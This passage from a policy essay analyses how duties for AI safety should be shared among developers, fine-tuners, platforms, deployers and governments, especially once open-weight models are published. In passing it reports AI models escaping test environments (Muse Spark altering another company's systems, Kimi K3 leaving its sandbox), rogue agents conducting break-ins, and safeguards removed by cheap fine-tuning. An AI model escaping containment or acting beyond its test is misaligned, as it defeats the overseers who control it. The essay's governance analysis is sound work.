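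The European Commission may soon have to choose between these readings. Constantin reports that its AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. The Commission's requests to leading developers cover security, external evaluation and how the developers monitor the use of their models.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations.

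According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Treating them that way might avoid part of the dispute, because both companies already sell advanced models in the EU and must assess those models' risks. The Commission could therefore examine whether their general precautions were adequate, but it would still have to connect a failure in testing to a model that the Act covers.

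### The Senate hearing

On 30 September 2026, several US senators from both parties called for the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when the models are misused. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, they argued that this would give companies more incentive to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents.

Liability could work well for a victim that can prove a large loss, as Hugging Face might. It makes sense to extend liability to a user who directs an agent to break into a computer, but a hospital should not be liable for a hidden fault that only the developer could have found.

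The police tip would be a weak case for compensation, because the false report caused little measurable loss. The threat of a lawsuit would have given Anthropic little reason to search its logs sooner. A duty to monitor its tests would have applied from the first run, whether or not anyone suffered a loss.

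## Who holds the duty once the model weights are published?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it gives up control of the copies. Many people then each control a copy, and some modify theirs and pass it on, but no one controls them all. A chemical plant, by contrast, always has an operator, even if a court has to work out who it is. Lawmakers can put the main duty on the developer before it publishes, divide duties among the parties that handle the copies afterwards, or do some of both.

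### What publication changes

A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but cannot undo the release. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which had contributors from 30 countries, points out that nobody can withdraw all the copies of a published model or ensure that they all get safety updates.

The developer also stops seeing how people use the model. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) investigated American companies' use of Chinese models and found that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Tracing these versions is much harder than finding a piece of equipment, and replacing them can take months.

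Once the weights are published, whoever holds a copy decides whether to install corrections. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that when many products depend on a few open models, one uncorrected flaw can cause failures in all of them.

Further training can also weaken a model's safeguards, sometimes by accident. Someone who removes them on purpose can publish the modified model, and other people can then use it without special skill. The person in E might not have needed to train away the refusals, because somebody else could have done it first.

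### The benefits of open weights

With its own copy, the hospital group can keep patient records on its own computers, and no developer or foreign government can cut off the service, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026. Small firms can adapt open models to languages and specialist tasks that large developers neglect. Researchers can examine the weights directly and check the developer's claims, which they often cannot do through an API.

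Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 230 companies and organisations, argues that open models increase competition and give defenders against cyberattacks the same tools as attackers. The signatories accept that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Many of them have a commercial interest because they sell computing power or build products on open models, but the benefits they describe are real.

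Dario Amodei, whose company sells closed models, agrees with much of this. In Anthropic's statement on the subject, he calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he doubts that openness always helps defenders more than attackers. A very capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while the defence could take years. He thinks tests before release should settle such questions.

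A duty that led developers to publish fewer models would therefore have a downside. The usual way to weigh this is by marginal risk, which is how much a release raises or lowers a risk compared with closed models and other existing tools. A model that gives a criminal nothing new has little marginal risk.

This is a sensible test for one release, but it can mislead over several. Suppose each of ten releases raises a risk by 5% compared with the tools available just before it. The total increase is

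1.05¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 0.63,

or 63%, although each release looked acceptable. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend for this reason.

### The developer before release

Before release, the developer still controls the training data, the tests, the documentation and the decision to publish. A duty at this stage could prevent some harms that no later duty can.

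Before publishing a model's weights, the developer would have to test the model and also assess what a skilled and well-funded group could make it do after removing the safeguards. The developer can rely on its filters and its power to close accounts only when it hosts the model. Tse and colleagues therefore say that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one.

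The developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. According to studies that Tse and colleagues cite, models trained on filtered data resist later harmful training far better than models whose developers added safeguards afterwards, and the filtering did not reduce performance on unrelated tasks. By contrast, researchers have needed very little further training to restore knowledge that some of the best methods had removed from a finished model.

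Filtering training data has limits. A user can give the model the missing information, for example by connecting it to a collection of documents, and researchers do not yet know which training material produces which abilities. Filtering probably works better for specialised knowledge about pathogens than for hacking, which uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming. Still, only the developer can filter the original training data, and it has to do so before training, which is a good reason to start its duty early.

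A smaller duty could continue after release. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (2024) recommends that developers follow public discussion of their models, accept reports of incidents and set rules for ending support. If the developer closed down, someone else would have to do this work, as with orphan aircraft.

### Fine-tuners

The firm in B controls the training data it added and the version it offers to hospitals. Its duty matters most for accidents, because a firm that wants to sell a reliable product has a strong reason to correct any fault it finds.

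But it may not find the fault. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that well-meaning fine-tuners can weaken a model's safeguards through small changes, and that standard tests often miss the damage. Under the EU's one-third threshold, the firm in B would not have a model provider's duties, so nobody would have to check for this damage.

The developer could help by publishing its safety tests with the weights. The firm in B could then run them on both the original model and the medical version and compare the results. The firm should also have to state which model and version it started from, so that its customers know when a warning applies to them. These duties would be a small burden, but they would not affect the person in E, who wants the safeguards gone.

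### Download platforms

A download platform controls who may upload a model, what information appears beside it, whether it shows up in searches and whether people can still download it.

Partnership on AI suggests that platforms take reports of harmful models, check them against published rules, and warn or suspend the people who uploaded them. For some models, a platform could also review the documentation before accepting an upload. One objection is that developers, who often update a model many times while working on it, would have to wait for each review. Another is that reviewing uploads may make a platform look like a publisher, and it could then be answerable for everything on its site.

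The number of models is also a problem. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that platforms such as Hugging Face can struggle to identify and remove models that break their rules. Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, has more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face alone, according to Cheung and Wang's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026). If a basic safety test took an hour per model, testing them all would take more than 11 years on one machine, or about six weeks on 100. A large platform could perhaps do this. Testing how easily someone could remove each model's safeguards would take much longer.

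A duty to act on reports seems more realistic than a duty to inspect everything. If a researcher shows that a model on the platform in C has had its refusals removed and can help with break-ins, the platform should have to respond within a fixed time. It should also look for other copies on its site, because people can re-upload the model under a new name. Tse and colleagues point out that the original developer's use restrictions often disappear when somebody uploads a modified version.

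Platforms could also help with accidents. A platform that required an account to download certain models would have a list of who downloaded them, and could write to the hospital group when the firm in B reported a fault. The list would miss anyone who got a copy from somebody else, and some people have good reasons to download a model anonymously. Requiring an account would be easier to justify for very capable models and those meant for hospitals than for every model on the site.

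### Companies that supply computing power

Some companies host open-weight models that customers send requests to. Such a company can monitor use, close accounts and install a corrected version for all its customers at once, as a developer can when it hosts its own model. It should therefore have many of the same duties.

A company that only rents out machines normally cannot see what its customers run, so its duty could be limited to checking their identities and closing an account after a credible report of misuse.

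How much these duties would achieve depends on how many people need to rent computing power. Tse and colleagues say the largest open models take substantial computing power to run and fine-tune, so the risk of deliberate misuse is concentrated among well-resourced groups. Cheung and Wang interviewed an engineer at Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, who made a similar argument for why publication changes little. But Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that other open models are small enough to run on a personal device. Eight small desktop computers can run much larger ones. A duty on computing companies would make large-scale misuse harder, but the person in E could avoid that duty by buying the machines.

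### Deployers and users

The hospital group in D controls how its staff use the summaries, whether a doctor checks them, and when to replace the model. A hospital that runs its own copy has to look for warnings and install corrections itself, so its duty should be heavier than if it used a hosted model.

The hospital can follow warnings only if it knows which model it has. In November 2026 the Trump administration was considering a rule that would require companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Airbnb, for example, uses the Chinese model Qwen for customer service. The proposed rule is meant to discourage companies from using these models, but a similar rule for models from any country could help authorities build a register of high-risk deployers, like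 those for aircraft. Suppliers would have to tell hospitals which models their products contain, since many hospitals could not find out for themselves.

Most users can do little beyond reporting mistakes. The person in E already has a duty not to break into computers and ignores it. Adding a duty to keep the model's safeguards in place would give prosecutors another charge if the police found this person, but it would probably not prevent the break-ins.

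### Release or later control?

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that a developer should have to reduce a model's risks to an acceptable level whether or not it plans to publish the weights. His example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model. A testing company's mistake let the model reach the internet during a cybersecurity test, and it altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. Requiring less testing of the new version because of that plan would make no sense, yet the US government's voluntary safety reviews apparently leave out open-weight models.

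The main duty naturally falls at release, because that is the last time one company can act on a test result for every copy. Before then, the developer should test the model with its safeguards removed, and not publish it if it would be too dangerous in that state. Such a test answers critics who say testing is pointless when anyone can remove the safeguards. It is a better answer than MacCarthy's, which is that people can get around the safeguards of closed models too. MacCarthy is right about that, but the developer of a closed model can respond by closing an account.

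Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source software project Drupal, instead divides responsibility among several parties in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). He would make developers responsible for testing and release decisions, platforms for showing where a model came from and checking its files, product makers for what their products can do, and users for deliberate misuse. The Drupal project, for example, is not responsible for a fraudulent website that someone builds with its software. But when it learns of a security flaw, it prepares a fix and tells site owners to install it.

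Buytaert would let a government block a model's release only with clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm, such as mass deaths, much easier than it already is, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. He accepts that release could be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control over such a model. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had become that dangerous, but he thought one eventually would.

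MacCarthy and Buytaert would both require the developer to test. They differ mainly on what should happen when the results are bad or unclear. MacCarthy would prohibit a model that fails its assessment, while Buytaert would make the government prove its case.

Buytaert's approach works well for the missed allergy, because the firm in B and the hospital each controlled something that could have prevented the mistake and had reason to use it. For the break-ins, his approach gives most of the responsibility to the person in E, who will not accept it. The platform might have removed one copy, but only the developer could have kept the model from the public. The developer's duty before release should therefore be strictest for capabilities that would be dangerous if used by someone who ignores the law.

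In September and October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks using an open-source hacking tool that ran on an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to public reports that the House Homeland Security Committee cites. The attack probably falls short of Buytaert's definition of a catastrophe. We also don't know whether the attacker could have done the same with a closed model, which matters a great deal to the case for blocking open-weight releases.

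### Staged release

A developer can release a model in stages, first to a few trusted testers and then through an API, and publish the weights only if nothing serious goes wrong. Özcan and colleagues favour this approach, and would allow publication only with credible evidence that the developer can reduce the risks effectively. Some Chinese legal scholars support tiers, in which developers could publish basic models but would have to keep the most sensitive ones closed, though China has not made this law.

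The most detailed version is the framework by Tse and colleagues, which Z.AI and Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, published in November 2026. It sorts models into three zones:

| Zone | Risk, including from modified versions | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable | Publishes the weights with documentation and follows reports of their effects |
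| Yellow | Tolerable only with precautions by the developer and the platforms | Releases the model in stages, limits access to approved users, or offers only an API while it evaluates publication |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends or postpones release until it has evaluated the model again |

If new evidence moves a published model into the red zone, the developer cannot withdraw it. Platforms, deployers and governments then have to limit the damage.

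The framework has no numerical boundary between the zones, so the developer has to weigh where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could cope. Tse and colleagues accept that different parties will reach different conclusions about the same model. A company under commercial pressure could therefore call its model green when a cautious rival would call it yellow. A law based on the zones would need an outside body to check the classification.

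Tse and colleagues also do not examine how publication affects the risk that a model escapes human control, because they see no substantial evidence that publication increases that risk. Such evidence may yet emerge. MacCarthy reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped from its test environment but did not enter anyone else's systems. The developer of a published model would not be monitoring it if it did the same on a stranger's computer.

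Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in August 2026. The company says it first gave the model to approved security partners in controlled settings, then widened access and offered an API. It published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations and release preparations.

The staged release probably gave the partners time to find and repair software weaknesses before attackers had the model, but it did not prevent a powerful hacking tool from becoming public. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has identified a Z.AI model, probably GLM-5.3, as the open-weight model most capable of cyberattacks. An American developer reported in September that Z.AI's newest open model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which, five months earlier, Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general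 release. The value of a staged release depends on how much defenders can repair before the last stage.

Tse and colleagues say that nobody has settled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes after release. They leave the question open and rely partly on transparency and outside scrutiny. These can reveal a dangerous version, but they do not oblige anyone to act on it. Z.AI has an interest in the answer because it would be an obvious candidate for part of that duty.

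### The EU's open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act exempts providers from some duties if their general-purpose models qualify as free and open-source. These providers do not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform firms that build on their models, or, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They still have duties on copyright and training content.

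To qualify, the licence must let anyone use, change and distribute the model, and the provider must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. The Commission's guidelines exclude models that are only for research or non-commercial use, and models whose licence requires large commercial users to obtain a separate licence. According to the House committee, some newer Chinese models have licences that require large users to negotiate separate agreements. Those models would probably not qualify.

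The rationale for the exemption, that an open model is already fairly transparent, is only partly convincing. The firm in B can examine the model's billions of weights without learning that it leaves allergies out of summaries, while the developer may already have a test result that shows it. The exemption could still require a short disclosure of known faults, which even a volunteer project could easily provide.

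Models with systemic risk lose the exemption. The Act's preamble says that openness is not a sufficient reason to excuse them from the rules. It adds that compliance measures may be harder to carry out after an open-source release, and that early notice to the Commission is therefore especially valuable. Outside inspection of a released model can reveal a danger, but only after copies are in circulation.

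The developer in A is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so it would not be exempt. Özcan and colleagues explain that published models are hard to monitor, so the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties, emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to firms that build on the models.

Once the weights are public, a Commission order to withdraw the model would do little more than close the developer's own download page. The Commission's power to examine a model and demand changes would be much more useful before publication.

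A separate exemption covers open-source AI systems, as opposed to models, unless the system is high-risk. If the summary tool from the firm in B is high-risk, the firm would still have a provider's duties once those rules apply, even if it published the tool free of charge.

### The 2026 debate on a ban

In July 2026 Kimi K3 came close to the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered measures against Chinese developers that it suspected of copying American models' abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The industry's open letter followed on 24 July, with signatories including Google, Meta and OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

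Some critics had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open-weight models to protect its business. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, was among those who warned that large companies could use closer scrutiny of open models to keep out competitors (Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026)). Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated such a ban. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent attacks, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

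Amodei's argument against that kind of ban is good. The ban would have taken useful tools from companies like Airbnb and left the person in E unaffected. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* adds that bans invite retaliation and weaken the incentive to innovate. It compares them to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which raised prices.

MacCarthy also opposes banning open models in general, but he would ban any model, open or closed, that failed a safety assessment. The usual objection is that weights spread around the world within minutes, so only law-abiding people would obey the ban. He replies that people would still need a platform to download the model or a cloud company to run it, and that American law can reach both. He compares the ban to gun control, which he thinks works even though some criminals keep their guns.

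The comparison with guns is fair for casual users. If the main platforms removed a dangerous model, most people would never find it, and companies would stop building on it. But one person can easily copy a model for thousands of others, which is not true of guns. A skilled attacker who already had the weights would lose very little. A ban would therefore work best before publication, when the developer still has the only copies.

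A government that required permission to publish would also face legal difficulties. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether American law treats weights as speech, and argues that any licensing system should protect free speech either way. Buytaert's second condition is a practical difficulty. If the US blocks a release and a developer abroad publishes a similar model a few months later, the American developer has lost its market and the block has only delayed the danger. The delay may still be worthwhile if defenders use it, but a lasting restriction would need the cooperation of other countries where developers can build such models.

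## What if the responsible party is in another country?

An inspector generally has no power outside their own country, and the company that could correct an AI model is often abroad. Other industries address this partly by treaty. Under ADR, a treaty on transporting dangerous goods by road, each country enforces shared rules on its own roads. Aviation law assigns separate tasks to the countries where an aircraft is designed and registered. No comparable treaty assigns safety duties for AI models, so each country needs a legal basis for applying its own rules to a foreign company and a way to enforce them.

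### How the AI Act reaches companies abroad

The EU's AI Act covers foreign companies mainly through their access to the EU market. Any company that places a general-purpose model on that market is the model's provider, wherever it is based. According to the European Commission, a company does this when it first makes the model available in the EU, whether through an API, a cloud service, a download or a finished application. Using the model internally can also count, if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. Models offered free of charge count too, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). If country D is in the EU, the developer in A became a provider as soon as it offered its API to customers there.

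The Act also applies when people in the EU use a system's output. Suppose the firm in B runs its summary tool on its own computers, and the hospital group in D sends it patient records and receives summaries. Article 2 covers the firm even though the system never enters D. The Act's preamble limits this to output the company intended for use in the EU, which protects a foreign firm whose customer happens to forward a summary to Paris. The rule refers to systems, not models, so it fits the firm in B better than the developer in A.

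These provisions determine whether the Act applies, but a developer with no staff, property or sales in the EU could ignore a fine. The Commission's best threat is to shut the developer out of the EU market. That should worry a company that sells API access to European customers, but a developer that gives its weights away has much less to lose.

### The authorised representative

The Act therefore also requires a non-EU provider of a general-purpose model to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places the model on the market. The open-source exemption would not excuse the developer in A from this duty.

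Under Article 54 of the EU AI Act, the representative checks that the provider has written the technical documentation and met its other duties. It keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years and answers requests from the Commission's AI Office. If it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. The duty to resign gives a careful representative some influence, but the AI Office can lose its local contact just when the provider stops cooperating.

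EU chemicals law has a stronger version of this role. REACH, a regulation adopted in 2006, requires companies to register most chemicals that they make or import in quantities of at least a tonne a year. Each importer of a foreign chemical normally has this duty, but the manufacturer can instead appoint an "only representative" to take it over from all the importers.

| | Authorised representative for an AI model | Only representative under REACH |
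|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Compulsory, apart from the open-source exemption | Optional |
| Main duty | Check and keep the provider's documents, and cooperate with the authority | Carry out the importers' duties, including registration |
| Expertise | The Act sets no technical qualification | Must have enough practical experience of handling chemicals |
| Customer records | None required | Quantities imported and the customers who bought them |
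| If nobody is appointed | The provider breaks the Act, but nobody in the EU takes over its duties | Each importer must register the chemical itself |

The last row matters most to an inspector. A drum of foreign solvent has to cross a border, so there is nearly always an importer to hold responsible. When a hospital downloads a foreign model, nothing passes through customs, and the Act's definition of an importer covers only AI systems, not models.

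Neither kind of representative controls the hazard. An only representative may never see the solvent, and the operator of the plant that stores it still has to prevent a leak. The representative of the developer in A could pass on a warning about dropped details, but it could not retrain the model or withdraw anyone's copy. The Act's fines for general-purpose models apply to providers, not their representatives, so a small office that keeps records might be enough to fill the role.

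Lawmakers could make the representative's role more useful by adding a requirement to keep customer records, as REACH does. The representative could then keep a register of high-risk deployers, like the registers for aircraft, and send those deployers warnings and corrections.

### When the developer excludes the EU

Some developers do not want to serve the EU. Tencent, for example, has released several of its Hunyuan models under a licence that excludes the EU, Britain and South Korea.

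Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a developer that supplies a model outside the EU normally remains its provider if another firm builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU. But if the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the model's distribution and use in the EU, including as part of other companies' systems, the firm that brings the model into the EU becomes the provider.

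This could be very hard on the firm in B, whose fine-tuning would normally be far too small to give it a model provider's duties. If the developer in A had excluded the EU, the firm would become the provider of the original model and have to assess that model's systemic risks without having seen the training data. The firm would probably have to choose another model, which may be what the Commission wants.

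The rule is fair when a developer actually stays out of the EU market, for example by denying European customers access to its API. With downloadable weights, a sentence in the licence may transfer the duty even though the files remain just as easy to download in the EU. The Commission could insist on reasonable steps, such as blocking downloads from European addresses, before it accepts that a developer has excluded the market. Businesses would notice such a block, even though people could get around it.

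### Chinese models in American companies

Chinese open-weight models in the United States are a useful test, because American regulators can easily reach the companies that use them but have little power over the developers. Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republicans who chair two House committees, published a report on these models on 20 November 2026 (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026), after spending seven months investigating Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

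IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports the lawmakers' finding that Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The lawmakers also found that DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and that Anysphere had built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a Moonshot model. The public learned of Composer 2's origin only when an independent developer identified it.

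Airbnb and DoorDash told the investigators that they had no contracts with Chinese developers and had not paid any. An American user therefore has no agreement that lets it demand test results, and a regulator cannot trace the models through payments. Yet Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads on the leading site for open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

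The chairs mainly warn about dependence. The House Homeland Security Committee compares the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. DoorDash's evidence only partly supports the warning. The company said replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. A downloaded model also keeps working if its developer changes the terms for newer versions. The committees accept that running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China.

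The chairs' warnings about security are harder to dismiss. Bot Mutiny reports that they cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. A company could easily miss this, because its test prompts would probably not mention those topics. The chairs also report that the newest model from Z.AI, which they call Zhipu, originally refused about 95% of harmful requests, and that further training costing an estimated $4,400 reduced this to between 3% and 6%. This is a serious problem, but, as Amodei argued, keeping the model out of American businesses would not solve it.

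### The proposed bar

One of the report's 12 recommendations would bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and sensitive functions of critical infrastructure, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. Bot Mutiny adds that the bar would also cover federal systems and have a narrow waiver process. The chairs also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. To give companies an alternative, they would let American developers of open-weight models use federal computing resources, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

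The bar would place no duty on the Chinese developer. An American contractor would instead have to find out which models its software contained and remove the forbidden ones. If its programmers used Composer 2, the contractor would need to know about that model's link to Moonshot, so the bar depends on the bill of materials. If a designer is abroad, British construction law similarly places the duty on whoever ordered the drawings.

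This allocation helps enforcement because a contractor is easy to locate and wants to keep its contracts. Most contractors can also fulfill the duty once suppliers tell them the truth, because they can stop using a model without understanding how it works.

But a contractor could comply without making its system any safer. Suppose a government hospital replaced Qwen with an American model that also left allergies out of summaries. The hospital would comply because the bar depends on where a model came from and requires no test of the replacement. A rule about origin makes sense for deliberate sabotage, which tests might miss. For ordinary faults, the hospital would still need a separate duty to check the summaries.

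Congress was already considering similar rules. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes a House bill, the China FIREWALL Act, that would stop federal agencies from buying restricted Chinese models or software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would apply to the Department of Defense and include "derivative models", which are substantially derived from a restricted model, for example by fine-tuning it, merging it with another or training on its outputs. Neither bill was law in mid-October.

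The Senate's definition closes the loophole of renaming a model, but a contractor may be unable to apply it because model cards have gaps, as Chae and colleagues found. A contractor should therefore be able to rely on its supplier's written statement unless it has reason to doubt that statement, much as a carrier may rely on the sender's description of what is inside a drum.

The administration has also considered putting the duty on hosts. In September, Lawfare described reports of a possible executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. A few large platforms would be easier to supervise than thousands of contractors. However, a platform liable for every Chinese model it hosts might delete them all, including harmless ones that researchers use.

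### Export controls before and after publication

Export controls put the duty on the domestic company that has the technology. The company needs a licence before it can supply certain foreigners, so the government does not have to enforce the rules against the foreigners themselves.

In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *The open weight paradox* notes that the rule excluded published weights. This was consistent with American export law, which generally leaves out technology that anyone can freely obtain. However, a developer would have needed a licence to send its weights to a single foreign customer, but could have published them worldwide without one. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

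The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was also an export control. According to Lawfare, it was the first that the United States had applied to an AI model instead of the chips used to train one. The order also covered foreigners inside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company could not check every user's nationality in real time. The next day, Z.AI released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that foreigners could download freely.

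The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) presents the reversal as evidence that such controls are hard to sustain while people can get similar capabilities elsewhere. That is plausible, but the government may also have lifted the order because it got the safeguards it wanted.

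Publication removes the developer from the list of companies that such an order can usefully address. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at this stage, but only at the right chokepoints, the places where a government can still block supply. The weights are no longer one of them. A copy still needs a computer to run on, however, which leaves several possibilities:

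- Customs officers can stop a shipment of chips, which hinders large-scale use much more than it hinders a single skilled attacker.
- American cloud companies could refuse to run a dangerous model for foreign customers, or report those who try. An earlier federal proposal for cloud companies to report on foreign customers never took effect.
- A developer still controls its next model until it publishes the weights, so a licence requirement at that point could prevent a release.

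The government can also put a foreign developer on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named companies. In September it was reportedly considering listing Moonshot. Listing a developer may slow its next model by making chips harder to buy, but it does not withdraw the last one or stop Americans from downloading it. Z.AI was already on the list when it released its most capable hacking model.

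### Which country could order what?

In the running example, each country has power over a different part of the problem. The table assumes that each has passed suitable laws and that D is in the EU:

| Country | Whom it can reach | What it could order |
|---|---|---|
| A | The developer | Before publication, test the model or keep the weights closed; afterwards, investigate faults and publish warnings and corrections |
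| B | The fine-tuner | Test and correct the medical version, stop supplying it and warn known customers |
| C | The download platform | Remove faulty or dangerous versions and hand over any download records |
| D | The hospital group; the developer and the firm in B if they want to keep their European customers | Stop using the summaries or check them; supply documents; correct the product or leave the market |
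| E | The person behind the break-ins, if the police can find them | Hand over the computers and stand trial |

D has most of the powers it needs to deal with the missed allergy. It can protect its own patients by stopping the hospital from using the tool, even if every foreign company ignores its letters. It would need help from B to get the medical version corrected, and from C to find other hospitals that had downloaded it. Health regulators already have a good reason to cooperate, since the same version could be in use in all their countries.

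The break-ins are much harder to deal with. Only A could have ordered the developer to keep the weights closed, and the victims may all live elsewhere. A's government might also see a popular open model as a national success. The victims' countries have the strongest reason to prevent publication but can only threaten to shut the developer out of their markets, which may matter little if the model is free. After publication, they depend on the police in E. If those police will not help, the remaining options are mostly defensive, such as repairing vulnerable software before the attacker finds it.

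## Should duties attach to the model, the use or the company?

Every AI safety law has a trigger, a fact that determines who it covers. A model-based law applies to anyone who makes a model with certain properties, such as a large amount of training compute. A use-based law applies to anyone who uses any AI model for certain purposes, such as summarising patient records. A company-based law applies to certain kinds of organisation, such as those that spend heavily on AI research, and can cover everything they do with AI. Lawmakers can also combine these triggers, as the American state laws do with training compute and revenue.

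American state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150 (Curl and Rozenshtein, *Mapping AI Policy*, 2026). Their subjects included deepfakes, biased decisions and rogue AI systems, so a single trigger for legal duties is unlikely to suit them all. In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, Stout (2026) thinks the hard question is where a risk attaches and whether a proposed law targets that point. The risk of a missed allergy arises on a hospital ward, while the risk that a spy steals a training method arises inside the developer.

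### Four principles that can disagree

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, proposes four principles for dividing duties along the AI value chain:

- Control: the more a party controls the design or operation of the AI, the more responsible it is for preventing harm.
- Foreseeability: a duty should fall on the party that can reasonably foresee the harm and prevent it.
- Benefit: whoever profits from the AI should bear a matching share of the burden, much as a polluter pays for pollution.
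- Capability: a duty should fall on the party with the skill, money and technical access to carry it out.

For a hosted model, these principles often all point to the developer, which controls the weights, knows the model's general weaknesses, collects the fees and employs the experts. Teichmann says the principles "work together". In his example, the accuracy of a high-risk system, the developer trains a reliable model and discloses its limits, the firm that builds the product tests it for the intended task, and the deployer monitors the results.

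Once the developer publishes the weights, the principles can point to different parties. In the running example, they give these answers:

| Principle | Missed allergy | Break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The firm in B over the medical version; the hospital group over its use | The person in E |
| Foreseeability | The developer for dropped details in general; the firm and the hospital for allergies | The developer, since people often remove refusals |
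| Benefit | The firm and the hospital; the developer may earn nothing | The person in E |
| Capability | The developer for the underlying fault; the hospital for checking summaries | The developer before publication; nobody afterwards |

Suppose the underlying fault needs expensive retraining, and the firm in B, which controls the medical version, has six employees and cannot afford it. The developer could do the retraining but no longer controls the copies.

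Teichmann discusses the small fine-tuner and the open model separately. He suggests that a small company that fine-tunes an open model should document its limits and test it for the narrower use, and leave the "heavy lifting" to the original provider. But he also says that once a model is "in the wild", the burden shifts from the original provider to whoever deploys it. So when a small company fine-tunes an open model, the original provider is responsible for repairs under the first suggestion but not under the second. For unclear cases, he asks who has both control over the relevant aspect of the model and the capability to fix it, but here nobody has both.

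Part of the conflict disappears if the duty starts before publication, when the developer has both control and capability. After publication, it is better to give the duty to stop using a faulty model to whoever has control, and the duty to repair it to whoever has the capability, since patients would not benefit from ordering a six-person firm to do work it cannot do.

Who benefits seems more useful for deciding who should pay for the safety work than for deciding who should do it. The firm in B could pay the developer, or another company, for a corrected model. But if the safety duty itself depended on who benefits, a developer that gave away a dangerous model would be excused.

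### The case for regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. They start by criticizing the alternatives. Their example of regulating by model is SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

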